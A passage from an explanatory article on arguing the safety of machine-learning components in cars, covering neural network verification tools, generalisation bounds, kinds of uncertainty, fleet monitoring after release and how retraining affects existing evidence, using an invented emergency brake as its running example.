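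A more promising method puts a second network in front of the first. In one of the problem sets, a generator produces runway images for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position across the taxiway, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A tool can then try to prove a claim for every image the generator produces from a range of these four inputs. This is much closer to a proof over the ODD than a certificate around single photographs is. But it requires a new premise, that the generator can produce every image the real camera will record. Two numbers can't describe every shadow, puddle and repair to the tarmac, and the only way to check the premise is to compare generated images with a sample of real ones.

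Some parts of a car are better suited to proof than the detector. CORA, one of the competing tools, can also verify that a network controlling a car keeps a safe distance over a period of time. Such a proof takes the measured distance to the car ahead as given. A developer could therefore prove that the planner brakes in time whenever the distances it receives are accurate enough, and use tests to argue that those distances are accurate enough.

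Anyone who relies on a proof also relies on the tool that produced it. In the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report on, a correct result earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. One problem set exists only to catch faulty tools. Every claim in it is false, so a tool that reports a proof has a bug. A tool can also write out its proof for a separate program to check, and Ladner and colleagues cite work that takes this approach.

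Some entrants don't always offer proofs. The tool NNV has an option for large networks that uses conformal prediction and gives only probabilistic guarantees. Another tool, SobolBox, samples inputs and searches for the extreme outputs, and its developers describe its positive results as "high-confidence but unsound". An assessor who receives a "verified" network should ask which kind of result this means. The tools' success rates also don't measure the networks' reliability, because the people who set the problems leave many cases out. For instance, they removed images from the vision transformer set if an attack succeeded on them or a simple method had already found a proof.

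### What learning theory can prove

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, railway and car industries, uses learning theory to distinguish three errors in a trained model. The approximation error arises because even the best network of the chosen design gives outputs that differ from the correct answers. The estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample. The optimisation error arises because training may not find the best network for those data.

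A generalisation bound limits how much worse a network can do on new inputs than on its training data. In 2020 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the company Daedalean examined such bounds as part of a possible route to approving neural networks in aircraft. The simplest version applies when training could have produced any of K different networks and the n training inputs are independent draws from the operating distribution. With confidence γ,

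true error ≤ training error + √[(ln K + ln(1/(1 − γ))) / (2n)]

K has to include every network that training might have chosen, because a network may fit its training data well by luck. A network with 13,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2^416,000 possible versions, so ln K is about 288,000. Reducing the square root to 1% takes about 1.4 billion independent training inputs. For a detector with 10 million weights and a million training images, the bound limits the true error rate to at most 1,053 percentage points above the training error, which is true of any detector because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

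Researchers have derived much tighter bounds, for example for networks that still work after heavy compression. But a developer who can collect a separate test set gains little from a training-data bound, because an ordinary test avoids most of the difficulty. If the team fixes the network before drawing the test data, K is 1, and with 10,000 inputs the square root is about 1.2%. If there are no failures, the exact binomial bound is tighter still, at 0.03%.

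All these bounds limit an average over one distribution, so a detector that misses every wheelchair user can satisfy them. Burton and Herd also point out that the premises often fail in practice because the samples aren't independent, the operating conditions differ from those in training, or there are too few data. The theory doesn't cover a wrong specification either, because Delseny and colleagues measure errors against a target function whose answers they assume are correct.

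### Different kinds of doubt

Burton and Herd sort the remaining doubts into four levels taken from the economist Sheila Dow. At level 1, the doubt comes from chance in the world itself. A camera that reports false objects at a constant rate still reports more of them in some weeks than in others. Level 2 concerns how strongly the data support an estimate, which a confidence interval expresses. Level 3 concerns whether the evidence is complete and relevant, for instance whether the test routes resemble customers' routes. At level 4, the developer can't assume it knows how the parts of the problem are related, such as which features of a scene make the network fail.

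At each level, the doubt is mild if the developer knows enough to judge precisely, severe if the developer can judge only partially or imprecisely, and amounts to ignorance if the developer has no basis for judging at all. Burton and Herd call an argument high-confidence if its claims carry only mild doubt at all four levels.

The levels help a developer see where more work would help most. If all the test hours come from twelve routes, another 10,000 hours on the same routes reduce the doubt at level 2 but hardly change it at level 3. The levels aren't measurements, though, and two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a doubt is mild or severe. Burton and Herd cite several methods that calculate one confidence value for a whole argument, but note that these also depend on subjective inputs.

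Burton and Herd distinguish applications by the source of uncertainty. A convincing argument may be possible if the environment and task are uncertain but the developer understands the system well, or if the network is opaque but the task is simple and well defined. If the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain, they consider a convincing argument inconceivable with current methods. A deep network that finds pedestrians in unrestricted city traffic seems to belong in this last group. However, Burton and Herd give no test for deciding which group an application belongs to, and they leave criteria for task complexity to future research. They advise restricting the conditions in which the system operates and lifting the restrictions as evidence accumulates.

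Later work tries to reduce the doubt at level 4 by writing down the missing relationships. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes a machine-checkable formal model of the conditions under which a system can operate safely, combining fixed constraints, probabilities and causal links. For the invented brake, such a model could show that a steel gantry causes both the camera's mistake and the radar's confirmation. The paper's driving examples mainly cover hazard analysis and the derivation of requirements. Zou and colleagues also see the method as a basis for verifying probabilistic guarantees, but these would hold on the road only as far as the model matches it, and the model would leave out any cause that nobody has thought of.

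### Whether numerical targets mislead

If nobody can put a number on the doubt about routes, definitions and future roads, a figure such as 95% may mislead more than it informs. For example, if an assessor believes there is a 10% chance that the test routes leave out something important, and γ = 95% allows a 5% chance of bad luck, the chance that the test misleads is up to 15%. Raising γ to 99.9% makes the test 2.3 times as long and reduces the total only to 10.1%. The 10% is a guess, but for any guess of that size, the routes are a larger source of doubt than bad luck, and a developer who raised γ and reported only that figure would neither reduce that doubt nor disclose it.

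The targets are still useful, because a failed test can be much more informative than a passed one. Suppose the camera produces 12 persistent false objects in 1,840 hours. A camera exactly at its limit would produce 3.7 on average, and the chance of it producing 12 or more is less than one in 2,000. Developers could excuse this result only by arguing that the routes were harder than customers' driving, not that the routes might have left something out. Without the target, the same team might have judged 12 to be acceptable. Numerical targets are therefore good for rejecting bad components, but accepting a component requires the other evidence as well.

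On a more relaxed view, all safety engineering relies on induction, so machine learning differs only in degree. Burton describes inference from evidence as inherent to most safety assurance. Bridge engineers, for example, test samples of steel, calculate the loads and trust that the rest of the steel is like the samples, which does not prove that the bridge will stand.

This is right about the logic, but the bridge engineer has a well-tested theory relating load to stress, so tests at two loads are informative about the loads between them. The detector's developer has no comparable theory to predict what a network will do with an image "between" two tested images. Delseny and colleagues name two differences from conventional software: learning algorithms are stochastic, and data rather than instructions determine what the component does. The randomness matters less once training has finished,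 because a frozen network can give the same output for the same input every time. The dependence on data is more important because an engineer can't read the network's rules and check them one by one.

A safety argument for a machine-learning component can be convincing. Burton and Herd cite a 2021 case in which Burton and co-authors argued for the safety of a simple learned function for chassis control. They find it convincing because the developers could determine the relevant properties of both the environment and the model with high certainty. That certainty is a matter of degree, and for a camera in city traffic it is so much lower that a developer can't claim the confidence people have in bridges.

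### What a fleet can reveal

Under ISO 21448, the argument continues after release, since Clause 13 covers monitoring in the field. UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, uses the term safety performance indicator for a measured value with a threshold that tests a claim in the safety case. Crossing the threshold puts the claim in doubt even if nobody has been hurt.

For the invented brake, the developer can choose an indicator for each inference. The number of persistent false objects per hour on customers' roads can be used to check whether the sample was representative. The share of those objects that the radar vetoes can be used to check the 90% figure, and the share of false brakings with another car close behind can be used to check the 5% figure in the chain from false braking to injury. A rise in any of these values over the years indicates that conditions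 have changed. False objects are fairly easy to confirm afterwards, because the car drives straight through the place where the camera reported a lorry. A missed pedestrian leaves no such trace in the camera's own record, so the developer needs the radar, the driver's braking or a later review of the images.

How quickly fleet data reveal a missed target depends on the type of event counted. The table assumes that every car drives one hour a day and that the developer fixes the observation period in advance. It also assumes that the alarm has a 90% chance of detecting a missed target and at most a 5% chance of going off if the rate is exactly at its limit.

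| Problem | Hours needed | 1,000 cars | 1 million cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| False braking at ten times the limit | 2,700 | 3 days | under a day |
| False braking at twice the limit | 62,000 | 62 days | under a day |
| Serious injuries at ten times the limit | 53 million | 146 years | 53 days |
| Serious injuries at twice the limit | 1.24 billion | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |

In the last case, a million cars would cause about 25 serious injuries before the alarm could be expected, twice as many as the criterion tolerates. The calculation also assumes complete records. If half of all false brakings go unreported, a fleet with twice the permitted rate appears to be exactly at the limit.

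A staged release reduces the harm from a wrong argument. Suppose the true rate of serious injuries is 100 times the criterion because the car brakes falsely 100 times too often. A thousand cars would then produce about 600 false brakings in 30 days instead of six, but on average only 0.03 serious injuries. The developer could stop the release long before anyone was likely to be hurt. Releasing a million cars at once would lead to about 30 serious injuries in the same period. A small fleet would not reveal the problem this early if the error were in the chain of probabilities. If false brakings are as rare as claimed but lead to injury 100 times as often, a thousand cars will probably show nothing unusual for years.

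Fleets also encounter rare conditions more often. If 1,000 cars each pass 50 pedestrians a day, together they pass about five wheelchair users a day, while the test on 10,000 pedestrians had a 37% chance of including none. But by then a detector that misses wheelchair users is already in use on public roads, unless the developer first runs it in customers' cars without letting it act.

Burton and Herd expect evidence to lose credibility when field data contradict it or its assumptions stop being true. The developer may then have to restrict the operating conditions, or withdraw the system from service until there is a new safety argument. The monitoring plan therefore needs to specify in advance who can order either step and what value of each indicator triggers it. Otherwise a developer under commercial pressure can explain away each alarm.

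### Which evidence survives retraining

Developers usually respond to a weakness by retraining the network with more data. This may remove the weakness, but it also creates a different component, and much of the existing evidence is about the old one.

| Evidence for the invented brake | After retraining the camera network |
|---|---|
| Rate of persistent false objects | Lapses until the team tests the new network |
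| Share of false objects that the radar vetoes | Needs a new check, because the new network makes different mistakes |
| Robustness certificates and confidence thresholds | Lapse |
| Shares of rain, night and gantries in operation | Remain valid for the same regions and use |
| Probabilities that lead from false braking to injury | Remain valid if the brake errs in similar traffic and brakes as hard as before |
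| Customers' hours with the old version | Count only as far as the developer can show that the new version is no worse |

Changing the chip a network runs on can invalidate earlier results. The points Burton and Herd say a developer has to examine include differences in numerical precision and the removal of parts of a network to save resources. A proof about a network with 32-bit weights doesn't automatically apply to the 8-bit version in the car.

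If the camera hardware is unchanged, the team can retest the new network by replaying the stored 1,840 hours. A hundred computers working at normal speed can do this in less than a day. At ten uncompressed frames a second, those hours take up about 410 terabytes, so the team has to plan the storage before the first test. Compression would save space, but the team would have to show that it doesn't change what the network detects.

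Burton and Herd want evidence that improving some properties doesn't make others unacceptably worse, so a better average isn't enough to justify updating the network. Suppose the old network missed 60 of 10,000 recorded people and the new one misses 40. The new network may have corrected 35 of the old misses and added 15 new ones. If nine of those 15 people are cyclists, the update has moved part of the risk onto cyclists, and the developer has to decide whether the remaining risk to them is acceptable. To detect such a shift, the developer has to compare the two versions person by person, on recordings that it didn't use to train either of them.
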